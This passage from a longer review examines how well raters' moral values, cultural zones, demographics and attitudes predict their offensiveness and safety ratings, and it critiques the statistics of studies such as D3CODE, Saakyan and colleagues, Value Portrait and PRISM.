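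Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, from 1.15 in Latin America and Oceania to 1.36 in sub-Saharan Africa, but only one of the six moral clusters did. That cluster's ratio of 1.46 was the highest of all, but *D3CODE* describes the cluster once as agreeing more with the moral statements and twice as agreeing less, so it's unclear what its members have in common. The cluster that agreed least with the statements had a ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed more with outsiders than with each other. After a correction for multiple tests, three regions and one moral cluster still had ratios significantly above 1.

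These results suggest the opposite of the main paper's abstract. Raters from the same region generally agreed with each other more than raters with similar moral scores did. Agreement was low within both kinds of group, ranging from .07 to .18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The regions disagreed most about comments that mention social groups. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, and majorities in the other four regions didn't. Any single comment is weak evidence of a regional difference, because a region's majority could be two people out of three. If 40% of people in a region would call a comment offensive, three randomly chosen raters will produce an "offensive" majority 35% of the time.

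### Whose judgments do the Jigsaw labels and Perspective API match?

Davani and colleagues also compared the majority vote in each region with the original Jigsaw labels and the Perspective API scores for the same comments. The Jigsaw labels correlated weakly with the votes in sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe. Perspective API's scores matched the regional votes better, especially those in Latin America and the Arab countries. Both the labels and the scores matched the votes in Oceania and the Sinosphere least.

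Davani and colleagues suggest that the pattern may arise because companies recruit many of their raters in the Global South. They also worry about Perspective API's low correlation with North American votes, since they assume that North American websites are its main users.

The mismatch may have other explanations. Half of the comments were chosen because Jigsaw's raters disagreed about them, so the Jigsaw labels were unlikely to match anyone's votes closely. Jigsaw's labels and Perspective API also measure toxicity, which is defined partly by whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, and a comment can be offensive without having that effect.

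The low correlations for Oceania and the Sinosphere could arise simply because people there call fewer comments offensive. A lower average rating doesn't in itself reduce a correlation, but when raters choose only between "offensive" and "not offensive", the highest possible correlation falls as one answer becomes rarer. If Perspective API's scores follow a bell curve, for example, they can correlate at up to .76 with votes that call 30% of comments offensive, but only at up to .65 with votes that call 15% offensive. A region whose people are hard to offend will therefore tend to have a lower correlation even if the classifier ranks the comments exactly as they would.

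Davani and colleagues calculated how well each rater agreed with Perspective API and compared this with the rater's moral concerns. Agreement rose by 0.027 for each extra point on care and had no significant link with purity. A typical difference in care therefore corresponds to a 0.02 difference in agreement. If agreement is measured as the share of comments on which the rater and Perspective API agree, this is less than one comment in 35.

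That result also doesn't show that Perspective API's scores reflect a concern for care. The classifier gives these comments fairly high scores (an average of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1), and people with high care scores find more of them offensive, so anyone who rates harshly, for whatever reason, may agree with it more. Comparing raters who are equally harsh but differ in care would show whether care itself makes a difference. The service closes on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so new comments can be scored for such a test only until then.

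### The 2026 reanalysis

Maurer and colleagues tested the link with care more stringently. Davani and colleagues had examined one moral foundation at a time, but the new analysis put all six into one multilevel model, along with country, age, gender, socio-economic status and many linguistic features of the comments, such as the number of slurs or long words. The model also included interactions, for example between gender and particular kinds of slur. It estimated 816 effects in all and pulled weak or uncertain ones towards zero. An effect "survived" if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 90% probability according to the model, excluded zero.

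About half of the surviving effects appeared in both random halves of the raters. Care was the only rater characteristic that survived on its own in both halves, while country, age, gender and the other five foundations did not. Roughly 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between a rater characteristic and the wording of a comment. For instance, women seemed to give higher ratings than men to comments with slurs related to prostitution.

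This makes it much less likely that the link with care is due to chance or to where people live. It doesn't make the link any larger, and Maurer and colleagues warn against comparing the sizes of their estimates because they standardized the linguistic features but not the foundation scores. Both halves also answered the questionnaire straight after their ratings, so if something about that procedure inflated the link in the original study, it would have inflated it in both halves.

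It is harder to interpret why purity did not pass this strict test. Its slope may have been too small. But the foundation scores are also correlated, and when two predictors overlap, a model of this kind may keep the stronger one and shrink the other. The result is consistent with purity having little influence on these ratings, but it does not prove that purity has none.

Maurer and colleagues applied the same method to three other English-language datasets. The table gives their sizes after the researchers had removed unsuitable data.

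| Dataset | Raters | Ratings | Rater characteristics that survived on their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 4,309 | 139,379 | Care |
| POPQUORN (offensiveness) | 262 | 13,036 | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | 17,693 | None |
| CTDP (toxicity) | 10,958 | 221,087 | Whether the rater is fine with seeing the comment, and whether they want it removed |

None of these three datasets includes a moral foundations questionnaire, so they can't confirm or refute the finding about care. But they do show that general facts about a rater rarely predict ratings by themselves. In the first two, most of the surviving effects came from features of the text, such as words with negative sentiment.

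Some rater characteristics predicted ratings only in combination. In the hate speech dataset, neither age nor ideology predicted ratings on its own, but older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. An analysis of age alone would show little effect because these opposite trends would average out.

CTDP is the largest of the four datasets, and Maurer and colleagues analysed three random parts of it, about 16% in total. Only two rater characteristics were retained in all three parts, and both were attitudes to the specific comment. Raters judged a comment less toxic if they were fine with seeing it and more toxic if they wanted it removed. General attitudes, such as how important religion is to the rater, were retained repeatedly only in combination with another rater characteristic, such as wanting the comment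 removed or having been the target of toxic comments.

Unlike a values score, a specific attitude can change from one comment to the next, so it can capture a person's reaction to a particular joke as well as their general harshness. But it explains very little, because wanting a comment removed is almost the same judgment as finding it toxic. If Ana said the joke about a prayer should be taken down, we could predict her rating of 5 quite confidently and still not know whether purity, tradition or something else explained both answers.

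## Country, demographics and attitudes as substitutes for values scores

A values questionnaire takes several minutes, and in D3CODE its scores explained little of the disagreement between raters. Many companies already know each rater's country, age and gender, and a few questions about the topic of the rated items would take less than a minute. If this information predicts ratings as well as a values score does, the questionnaire may be unnecessary.

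### What each substitute assumes

Hofstede's country scores describe whole nations by traits such as individualism. They originated in a survey of IBM employees, and Saakyan and colleagues note that no comparable international surveys have updated them. A researcher who gives every Brazilian rater Brazil's score assumes that IBM's staff there resembled other Brazilians, that the country has changed little since, and that each rater is typical of it.

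Cultural zones are based on newer and broader data. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey to place countries on a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival (a priority on physical and economic security) to self-expression. The axes capture over 70% of the variation between countries, but that figure excludes differences between people in the same country. The map groups countries with similar values and a shared history or religion, so the Philippines is in the Latin American zone. Some countries, including the United Arab Emirates, are missing from the map, so Saakyan and colleagues had to drop D3CODE's Emirati raters.

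Researchers can use demographic categories without a theory of values, but they assume that people of the same age, gender, ethnicity or education have had experiences that lead them to rate alike. Short attitude scales measure views on the subject of the rated items, such as racism, so researchers have to know that subject in advance. A scale about racism is unlikely to predict ratings of medical advice.

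### A country's average and a resident's values

Suppose purity scores average 3.2 in Portugal and 3.5 in Vietnam, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both. Ana lives in Portugal and scores 3.67. A researcher who used her country's average instead of her own score would conclude that she cares less about purity than a typical Vietnamese rater, although she actually cares more. If we picked one rater at random from each country, the Vietnamese rater would have the higher score only 60% of the time. Even if the averages differed by a full point, the figure would be only 81%.

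Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. Among D3CODE's raters, regional averages would fail to explain three quarters of the variance in purity scores and nearly all of the variance in care scores. Country averages may also relate to ratings differently than personal scores do, as the two slopes for care in D3CODE suggested.

Researchers must also decide which country to assign to each rater. A rater who was born in the Philippines, lives in London and holds a Spanish passport would be in the Latin American zone by birthplace, the English-speaking zone by residence and Catholic Europe by nationality. Saakyan and colleagues prefer country of birth or longest residence. They argue that recent immigrants may not have had time to adapt, and that crowdworkers with several nationalities may report whichever one gets them the best pay.

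They compared these options in three datasets using AIC, a measure of fit with a penalty for each added predictor. A negative change in AIC means cultural zones improved the model.

| Dataset | Country used to assign the zone | Change in AIC |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM (chatbot conversations) | Birth | −7.3 |
| PRISM | Residence | −4.2 |
| DIVE (AI-generated images) | Birth | −7.5 |
| DIVE | Nationality | +7.0 |
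| NLPositionality (online posts) | Longest residence | +4.3 |
| NLPositionality | Current residence | +5.1 |

In DIVE, whether zones appeared to matter at all depended on whether raters were grouped by country of birth or by nationality. All of DIVE's raters lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, so many of its zones consist of emigrants. Someone who left India for London may have different values from people who stayed.

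### Eight datasets with and without cultural zones

Saakyan and colleagues tested whether cultural zone predicts safety ratings beyond what demographics predict. For each of their eight datasets, they added age, gender and (where available) ethnicity to one version of their baseline model, cultural zone to another, and both to a third. The table shows how much each addition reduced the between-rater variance.

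| Dataset | Rated items | Demographics | Zone | Zone, added after demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% | −0.3%* |
| CulturalFrames | AI-generated images | 4.4%* | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| PRISM | Chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| NLPositionality | Online posts | 10.5%* | 1.7%* | 2.1%* |
| D3CODE | Online comments | 0.8% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
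| CREHate | Online posts | 5.6% | 0.4%* | 1.1% |
| Severity | Types of harmful content | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Average | | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

\* Not statistically significant.

Zone made a significant difference beyond demographics in six of the eight datasets, but a model with both typically left about 90% of the between-rater variance unexplained.

CulturalFrames raises the average for zone considerably. Without it, the average would be 3.2%. Raters in CulturalFrames judged a different set of images for each culture. If image generators portray some cultures more stereotypically than others, raters from those cultures will look harsher than they are. PRISM has a similar problem, because people rated their own chatbot conversations.

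Only two of the datasets, DIVE and DICES-990, had people from different zones judge the same AI outputs. In DIVE, zone explained no variance beyond demographics, perhaps because ethnicity overlaps with country of birth. In DICES-990, it explained a further 6.5% of the variance, but the raters all lived in the United States or India, so any other difference between the two groups, such as experience with chatbots, would appear as an effect of zone.

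None of the models included individual raters' values, so the study can't show whether differences in values explain the differences between zones, or whether zone would add anything to a values questionnaire. Researchers could test both questions with D3CODE, which contains MFQ-2 scores. In that dataset, zone accounts for 5.2% of the between-rater variance and care for roughly 1.6%, although all six foundations together would explain more than care alone.

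In an additional analysis, Saakyan and colleagues indirectly tested whether shared values explain why zones differ by replacing the zones with each country's scores on the map's two axes. If shared values do explain the differences, these scores should predict ratings about as well as the zones do. The best combination of scores fitted better than the zones in four datasets, worse in three and equally well in one. (The paper reports that zones fitted better in most datasets, but two of its tables give the NLPositionality result with the wrong sign.) In PRISM, zones predicted ratings significantly but the scores didn't predict them at all, so the zones there probably reflect something other than these two value dimensions.

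Demographic effects also varied between zones in D3CODE, the only dataset whose recruiters balanced age and gender within zones. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed the dataset and found that age and socio-economic status were related to ratings differently in Egypt than elsewhere. Models may therefore need to estimate the effect of a category such as "over 50" separately for each country.

### Items that only one group considers unsafe

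Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants to estimate how much a narrow rater pool would miss. They call an item culturally sensitive if people from exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. One D3CODE comment accused the Roman Catholic Church of taking decades to wise up. All five raters from the traditional, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but none of the eight from the secular, self-expression quadrant did.

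About 10% of items met the definition in most of the datasets, including 13.9% in DIVE and 13.1% in DICES-990. These are percentages of all items, although the paper's conclusion describes them as percentages of unsafe items.

The method estimates how likely it is that most people in each quadrant would call an item unsafe. If two out of three raters do so, the estimate is 0.6875, and if none of three does, it is 0.0625. With only these two quadrants, the probability that the first alone considers the item unsafe is

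0.6875 × (1 − 0.0625) = 0.64

Any value above 0.5 counts, so six people, three from each quadrant, are enough to classify an item as culturally sensitive. Chance can easily produce this result. If everyone in both quadrants had a 30% probability of calling the item unsafe, samples of three would flag it 17% of the time. Most items had more raters, which makes chance results less likely, except for items that about half of people everywhere consider unsafe. Raising the limit from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the share of culturally sensitive items to about 3%. Randomly shuffling raters between quadrants and repeating the count would show how many items are flagged by chance alone.

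The items need not relate to culture either. When raters from only one quadrant objected to an item, they were usually from the traditional, survival quadrant (289 of 485 items in D3CODE and 107 of 130 in DICES-990). If raters in that quadrant judge everything slightly more harshly, they will object to borderline items of every kind.

### Language models in place of raters

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace raters from each quadrant. They trained two models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, on some items from three datasets and prompted two others, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, to judge as people from each quadrant would. On DICES-990 and CREHate, the models did better than a baseline that always answers "unsafe", but they did not consistently do so on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. All four models are small,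 and much stronger ones have come out since, so these results are a poor guide to what language models can do now.

The trained models were slightly more useful for finding culturally sensitive items to send to human raters. Gemma reached an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for always answering "sensitive". F1 runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed items and false alarms.

### Attitudes towards the topic

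Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of attitude scales in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 American crowdworkers to rate 15 posts: five that expressed prejudice against Black people, five harmless ones in African American English and five with swearing. The workers then answered seven short scales and reported their politics, gender and race. The table shows the main correlations between these answers and each worker's average rating. A dash means that the paper reports no significant link.

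| Rater measure | Anti-Black posts, rated for racism | African American English, rated for racism | Swearing, rated for offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −.57 | .09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | .53 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −.47 | – | – |
| Altruism | .44 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −.44 | .08 (p < .075) | .17 |
| Traditionalism | −.24 | – | .25 |
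| Belief in correct English | −.17 | – | .11 |

The racist beliefs scale explains 33% of the variance in racism ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the posts in African American English. Traditionalism is the best predictor for swearing, explaining 6% of the variance.

The traditionalism and altruism scales come close to measuring basic values. Respondents rated aims such as "Traditions and customs" and equality as guiding principles in their lives, much as they would on Schwartz's first questionnaire. We can therefore compare values and attitudes among the same raters. For the anti-Black posts, traditionalism explains 6% of the variance and altruism 19%, compared with 33% for racist beliefs.

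The racist beliefs scale predicts ratings well but explains less about them, because it overlaps with the rating task, much as the MFQ-2's foul-language statement does. For example, one statement on the scale is that minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights, and one of the posts to be rated asks why there is no white history month.

The 33% also applies to averages over five posts, which cancel out much of the noise. In a second study, Sap and colleagues had 173 people rate 571 posts. Each post had six raters, who responded to only one statement from each scale. Hu and Collier (2024) calculated in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that attitudes and demographics together explained just 4.5% of the variance in this study's individual ratings. The drop is probably partly because racist beliefs go with lower ratings for some posts and higher ratings for others,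 and these effects partly cancel out in a model with a single slope for all posts.

A single question about politics could replace part of these scales. Conservatism correlated at .70 with racist beliefs and at .53 with traditionalism, although it predicted ratings less well than the best scale for each kind of post.

Personal information close to the topic also seems to help predict people's judgments of behaviour. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used Reddit users' other comments to predict their verdicts on whether someone had behaved badly. The model was right 71.4% of the time when given five comments that resembled the situation, and 67.1% when given five random ones. But always choosing the more common verdict would have been right about 70% of the time, so even the better model improved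 little on that baseline.

### How little demographics predict

Hu and Collier analysed ratings from ten tasks, such as judging toxicity, politeness and irony. All the available information about the raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variance, while similar information explained 72% of the variance in how Americans voted for president in 2012. This comparison exaggerates the contrast, because the voting model also included political attitudes, and because all voters answered the same question, whereas much of the variance in ratings comes from differences between texts.

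Newer work on AI has produced similar figures. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of human judgments of AI harm, demographic and psychological characteristics explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between them. The best predictors were experience of toxic content online and frequent use of social media, while race, income and the importance of religion were not selected as predictors. Ten of the 13 characteristics were statistically significant, but the model had no terms for individual raters, so it probably overstated the certainty of these effects. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compared five datasets and found the weakest demographic signal in safety ratings of chatbot conversations.

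Even when demographics explain only a small percentage of the differences between raters, that percentage can be partly due to chance. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), which introduced POPQUORN, reported that Hispanic raters gave offensiveness ratings 0.41 points lower than Asian raters, and Black raters gave ratings 0.18 points higher than Asian raters. Its model used 16 demographic categories to describe 246 raters. Even if none of these categories had a real effect, they would be expected to explain about 6.5% (16/245) of the differences between raters' averages.

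A better test is to predict the ratings of new people. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings, including safety ratings of chatbot conversations. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict a person's rating from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education. Demographics improved the predictions a little for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but an identification number for each rater improved them far more. Demographics made almost no difference for people with no ratings in the training data.

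Orlikowski and colleagues then found that demographics had seemed to help because the model used them to identify individual raters, rather than to learn how groups such as Asian men or graduates tend to rate. The gains came mainly from raters with a unique combination of demographics. In the offensiveness data, only one rater was an Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree, whereas 17 were white women in their fifties with a college degree. All the raters were American, so the study leaves open whether country would have helped. It also didn't include attitudes or values.

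Demographics are also a poor way to identify unreliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues used raters' demographic, psychological and behavioural characteristics to try to predict who would rate inconsistently in PluriHarms and PRISM. The few significant effects were too small to use for screening raters.

### Cost, privacy and explanation

The costs below assume that raters earn $12 an hour and answer questions at the PVQ-RR's pace of about seven statements a minute. The percentages come from studies that had people rate different items, so only large differences between them are very informative.

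| Measure | Cost per rater | Privacy risk | Differences between raters it explains | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's country scores | None if the country is known | Low | Unclear, with inconsistent results in D3CODE | Differences between countries |
| Cultural zone | None if the country of birth is known | Low, though birthplace can hint at ethnicity | About 5% on average | Differences between groups of countries, but not whether values cause them |
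| Demographics | A few cents | Medium, because ethnicity is protected data and rare combinations identify people | About 5% on average | Which groups differ, but not why |
| Attitude scale with five statements | About $0.15 | High, because it can reveal politics or prejudice | Up to 33% for closely matching posts, under 1% for others | Reactions to one topic, sometimes by asking nearly the same question |
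| MFQ-2 | About $1 | High, because it can reveal religion | About 1.6% for care in D3CODE | Whether broad moral concerns are linked to ratings |
| The rater's earlier ratings | None | Low if they stay within the company | More than demographics in Orlikowski and colleagues' tests | How a person rates, but not why |

Privacy is a better reason than cost to avoid a values questionnaire, but it is also a reason to avoid attitude scales, because a leaked score for racist beliefs could harm a rater more than a leaked score for loyalty.

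A company that only wants to predict its raters' judgments should start with their earlier ratings and, if it works on a single topic, add a short attitude scale. A values questionnaire makes more sense for a company that wants to know why people disagree across many topics. That company should then check whether the values scores improve a model that already includes country, demographics and attitudes.

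## What surveys predict about ratings of AI outputs, and what they miss

The raters in D3CODE judged comments written by people. Few researchers have given a values questionnaire to people who judged AI-generated text or images, and the most detailed study to do so had a different purpose.

### Value Portrait

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) used human raters to build a test of which values language models express. They collected 104 questions, half from people's chats with AI systems and half from an advice column and a Reddit forum. GPT-4o wrote five different responses to each question, 520 in total. Then 681 people rated how similar the responses were to their own thoughts, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and afterwards answered the PVQ-21. Each response had 46 raters on average.

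Han and colleagues correlated the ratings of each response with the raters' scores on each of the ten values. Of the 5,200 correlations, 549 (10.6%) were statistically significant and stronger than .30 in either direction. For example, one response advised a student whose best friend was taking drugs to bring in a trusted adult. Raters who valued conformity more tended to find this response closer to their own thoughts (.53), while those who valued self-direction more tended to find it less close (−.36).

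If values had nothing to do with the ratings, about 220 of the 5,200 correlations would still be above .30, because with 46 raters, two unrelated measures correlate that strongly about 4.3% of the time. Chance could therefore account for up to two fifths of the 549. The number due to chance could also be well above or below 220, because each person rated about 35 responses, and one unusual group of raters could produce many false correlations at once. The total is still good evidence that values are related to some of the ratings, but any single correlation is weak evidence.

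The correlations that passed the threshold are also probably too high. With 46 raters, an observed correlation of .30 is compatible with a true one from .01 to .54, and correlations inflated by chance are more likely to pass. The study must have missed many real links too. Han and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .30, but that takes about 85 raters. With 46, the chance is about 50%.

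Some published examples are hard to explain by values. A response that described love as connection, shared experience and dedication appealed more to people who rated power high (correlation .33) and benevolence low (−.31). So did advice to lonely people to get back in touch with family and old friends (.37 and −.34). If Han and colleagues centred each person's value scores on that person's average, as the mix of positive and negative correlations suggests, indiscriminate agreement could produce this pattern. People who agree equally with every PVQ description get centred scores of zero. Most people rate power below their personal average and benevolence above it, so a zero is unusually high for power and unusually low for benevolence. If the people who agree with everything also answer "very much like me" to every chatbot response, agreeing with chatbots will seem to go with valuing power.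 Han and colleagues filtered participants by attention checks, completion time and answer patterns, which should have removed the most obvious cases but perhaps not all.

Han and colleagues point out that their results fit Schwartz's circle. When ratings of a response correlated strongly with two values in the same direction, the values were within two steps of each other 84% of the time. But random ratings would tend to show this too, because people's scores on neighbouring values are correlated, so a rating that happens to correlate with one will often correlate with the other.

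Han and colleagues last revised the preprint in June 2025, and its record showed no correction notice as of November 2025. The more important limitation is that they asked about similarity to one's own thoughts rather than quality or safety. Ana, who opposes Sunday opening for shops, could consider a response in favour of it accurate, polite and harmless and still find it nothing like her own thoughts.

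### Related studies

Other studies have measured people's values alongside other kinds of judgment. *AI and My Values* (2026) gave the PVQ-RR to people who had chatted casually with a language model, to test how well the model could infer their values. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) combined the short form of the MFQ-1 with questions about whether particular uses of AI are acceptable. In the PVP dataset, 2,521 people with measured values and personality traits scored how persuasive images were. Information about the raters' psychology improved automated evaluation of the images, but this result may not carry over to safety ratings, because an image can be both persuasive and unsafe. Whether the MFQ-2 or a PVQ predicts safety ratings of AI outputs remains largely untested.

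### Moral concerns in raters' own comments

In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) looked for moral concerns but describe no values questionnaire. They recruited 637 people from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images. The images came from a collection of prompts that people had written to trick image generators into producing harmful pictures. Each rater scored about 50 images on how harmful they found them and how harmful they thought others would find them, and could add comments.

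GPT-4o coded each of the raters' 5,372 comments for the six foundations of the MFQ-2 and found a moral concern in 24% of them. Raters gave higher harm ratings when their comments expressed care (coefficient .79), equality (.76) or purity (.85). These coefficients are probably points on the five-point scale, in which case each is more than five times the slope for care in D3CODE (0.14).

That comparison is biased against the questionnaire. Raters write comments to explain their ratings, so the two should agree. An image of an injured child will also lead most people to write about suffering and give a high rating, in which case the link reflects the image much more than the rater. A rater's care score is the same for every image, so neither effect can strengthen its link to the ratings. Unlike a comment, though, the score is available before the rating, so it can be used to predict what a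 rater will do.

Comments also cover few ratings. Raters commented on 16.8% of the images they saw, and a third of raters never commented. Only about 4% of all ratings came with a moral comment. Coding the comments adds errors. For example, GPT-4o assigned purity to a comment noting that a set of pictures contained "some nudity", although the rater mentioned the nudity without objecting to it. To find out whether comments and questionnaires measure the same concerns, researchers could give the MFQ-2 to the same raters and check whether those with high purity scores write more about indecency.

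The comments revealed influences that no values questionnaire would capture. Raters called distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions didn't mention image quality, and some judged the prompt as well as the picture. They also thought images would harm other people more than themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, men's average ratings were 0.77 for harm to themselves and 1.13 for harm to others, and women's were 0.98 and 1.21. A rater who judges on behalf of others relies on beliefs about what upsets them, so her own values may matter less. The study's figures show more agreement among raters about harm to others (.66) than about harm to themselves (.57), although the reverse appears in the paper's text.

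### What people say they want from AI, and what they reward

Perhaps broad priorities fail to predict ratings because raters respond to concrete features of a text, such as its length. PRISM can be used to test this idea, though not with basic values. In late 2023, its participants rated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them, such as whether a model "produces factual and informative responses". The item closest to a values question was whether responses should reflect the participant's own values or culture. Its average importance was 54 out of 100, compared with 90 for being helpful and relevant.

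Participants then held up to seven conversations with chatbots. In each conversation, up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, the participant rated the top-scoring answer on each quality and rated how much each quality had mattered to their choice.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. They compared only answers to the same message, so a rater's general harshness and the topic could not affect the results. They also controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how ratings changed when a text feature increased by one standard deviation.

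| Feature of the answer | Did the survey ask about a matching quality? | Change in rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.6 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes, helpfulness | +3.7 |
| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | No | −2.1 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.9 |
| Coherence | Yes, fluency | +1.6 |
| Cautions and caveats | Yes, safety | +0.1 |

Length mattered most, although no survey question covered it. The five features without a matching survey question explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven with one. Raters may have preferred longer answers because they contained more useful information, not because they were longer. The answers were also short by current standards, with a median of 57 words, and 13% stopped mid-sentence because of a length limit. The preference for longer answers in 2023 may therefore not hold at the lengths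 common today.

### Priorities match perceptions better than text features

If stated priorities guide ratings, people who say they prioritize factual answers should reward them more than other people do. Chen and colleagues tested this with three measures of each quality, such as factual content. The simplest was a text feature chosen to match the quality, which for factual content was the count of numbers and capitalized words. The second combined all 12 text features, weighted by how well they predicted people's perceptions of the quality. The third was other participants' average perception of the model that wrote the answer, regardless of the answer's wording.

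The figures below are averages over the seven qualities. They show how much more a one-standard-deviation advantage in a quality is worth to someone who gives that quality one standard deviation more priority.

| Measure of the quality | Extra rating points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| A matching text feature | 0.00 | ±0.18 |
| A combination of 12 text features | 0.33 | ±0.27 |
| Other people's perceptions of the model | 0.85 | ±0.45 |

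Stated priorities therefore do help predict ratings, but only the third measure shows this clearly. One reason is that the text features were poor stand-ins. The count of numbers and capitalized words was almost unrelated to how factual people thought an answer was (.01), while length had a somewhat stronger link (.09). When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the wrong quality, the average effect disappeared (−0.06), so the effect isn't just due to some models being better at everything.

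The effect is still small. Suppose two raters differ by two standard deviations in how much they prioritize a quality, and one answer comes from a model that others perceive as one standard deviation better on that quality. The expected difference in how they reward that answer is 1.7 points out of 100. By comparison, the best and worst answers within a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

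Participants' specific requests predicted the weight they gave length better than their general priorities did. Chen and colleagues searched written feedback for comments about length, such as that an answer was too long or needed more detail. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when only earlier conversations were counted. A one-standard-deviation difference in these requests was associated with a 0.8-point difference in the weight of length. The seven priorities, measured relative to each other, did not significantly predict that weight. The search rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that a human coder found, so requests may predict the weight better than these figures suggest.

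Asking people to explain a choice doesn't solve the problem. In PRISM, people's reasons closely matched how they perceived the winning answer but had little to do with its measurable features. A rater may sincerely say she chose an answer because it was informative, when she found it informative partly because it was long. The same could apply to the comments about images, since raters can describe how a picture made them feel without knowing which details caused the feeling.

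### Why personal information barely improved predictions

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A basic model that used text features but no facts about the person was right for 65.8% of pairs. The table shows how accuracy changed with each addition to the model.

| Change to the basic model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stated priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
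| Stated priorities, combined with perceptions of the models | +0.02 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| The person's own feature weights from other conversations | −0.02 |
| Requests in the person's feedback on other conversations | +0.13 |
| A more flexible model with no personal information | +1.11 |

In 10,000 pairs, the best personal information would correct about 13 predictions, while the more flexible model would correct about 111. Even the gain of 0.13 percentage points from personal information is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues made 12 such comparisons without adjusting for multiple testing.

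People still seem to differ in how much they prefer longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people give to length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. A second method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm these differences, so the estimates depend on the statistical model being roughly right.

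The bigger obstacle is that a median of six conversations per person reveals very little about an individual. Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of their conversations, and the two estimates correlated at only .02 on average. In a simulation where people's weights really did differ by the estimated amount, the correlation for the length weight was still .04. At that rate, reaching a reliability of .70 would take roughly 150 conversations per person. This fits a follow-up of PRISM participants two years later, in which fine-tuning on individual preferences brought only marginal gains.

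For basic values and moral foundations, there is a further obstacle, which comes from the arithmetic of comparisons. A values score mainly helps to predict how harshly someone rates in general. When the same person compares two responses, that harshness cancels out:

rating of A − rating of B = (item term A − item term B) + c × values score × (feature of A − feature of B) + error

Here c is the interaction between the values score and some feature of the responses, such as mockery of religion. The rater term and the overall slope of the values score drop out of the comparison. Even if a questionnaire perfectly explained why Ana is harsher than Ben, it would help predict which of two responses she prefers only if it also predicted how she reacts to a feature on which the responses differ. Values scores are therefore likely to be even less useful to developers who train a reward model on comparisons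 than to those who collect ratings for a safety classifier.

### Different readings of the same text

A value can affect a rating only if the rater thinks the value is relevant to the text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to judge how strongly social media posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. After learning what the values mean and passing a short test, each rater judged 30 of 5,211 posts, which were written by people rather than AI.

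When two people judged the same post, their scores for the 19 values had an average rank correlation of only .20. One post pointed out that not every disability is visible. All its raters saw concern for others in it and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Epstein and colleagues warn that their measure is strict because many posts express few values. Most scores are therefore zero, and two raters who each notice a different faint value can end up with a negative correlation. The .20 is more useful as a baseline for comparing methods than as a measure of how differently people see the world.

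Disagreement about what a text means would weaken the link between raters' values and their ratings. Suppose a strong concern for purity raises offensiveness ratings by 0.4 points among people who think a joke about a pilgrimage mocks something sacred, but has no effect among people who think the joke is about sore feet. If half of the raters read it each way, the average effect is 0.2 points.

But people's own values also seem to influence what they notice. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and societal security, people who held the value were more likely to see it in a post. Chance would produce about one such result. A habit of choosing high numbers could explain part of the pattern. If the effect is real, it could strengthen the link between values and ratings. Someone who cares about security might be quicker to see a threat to it in a chatbot's answer and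 more upset by that threat.

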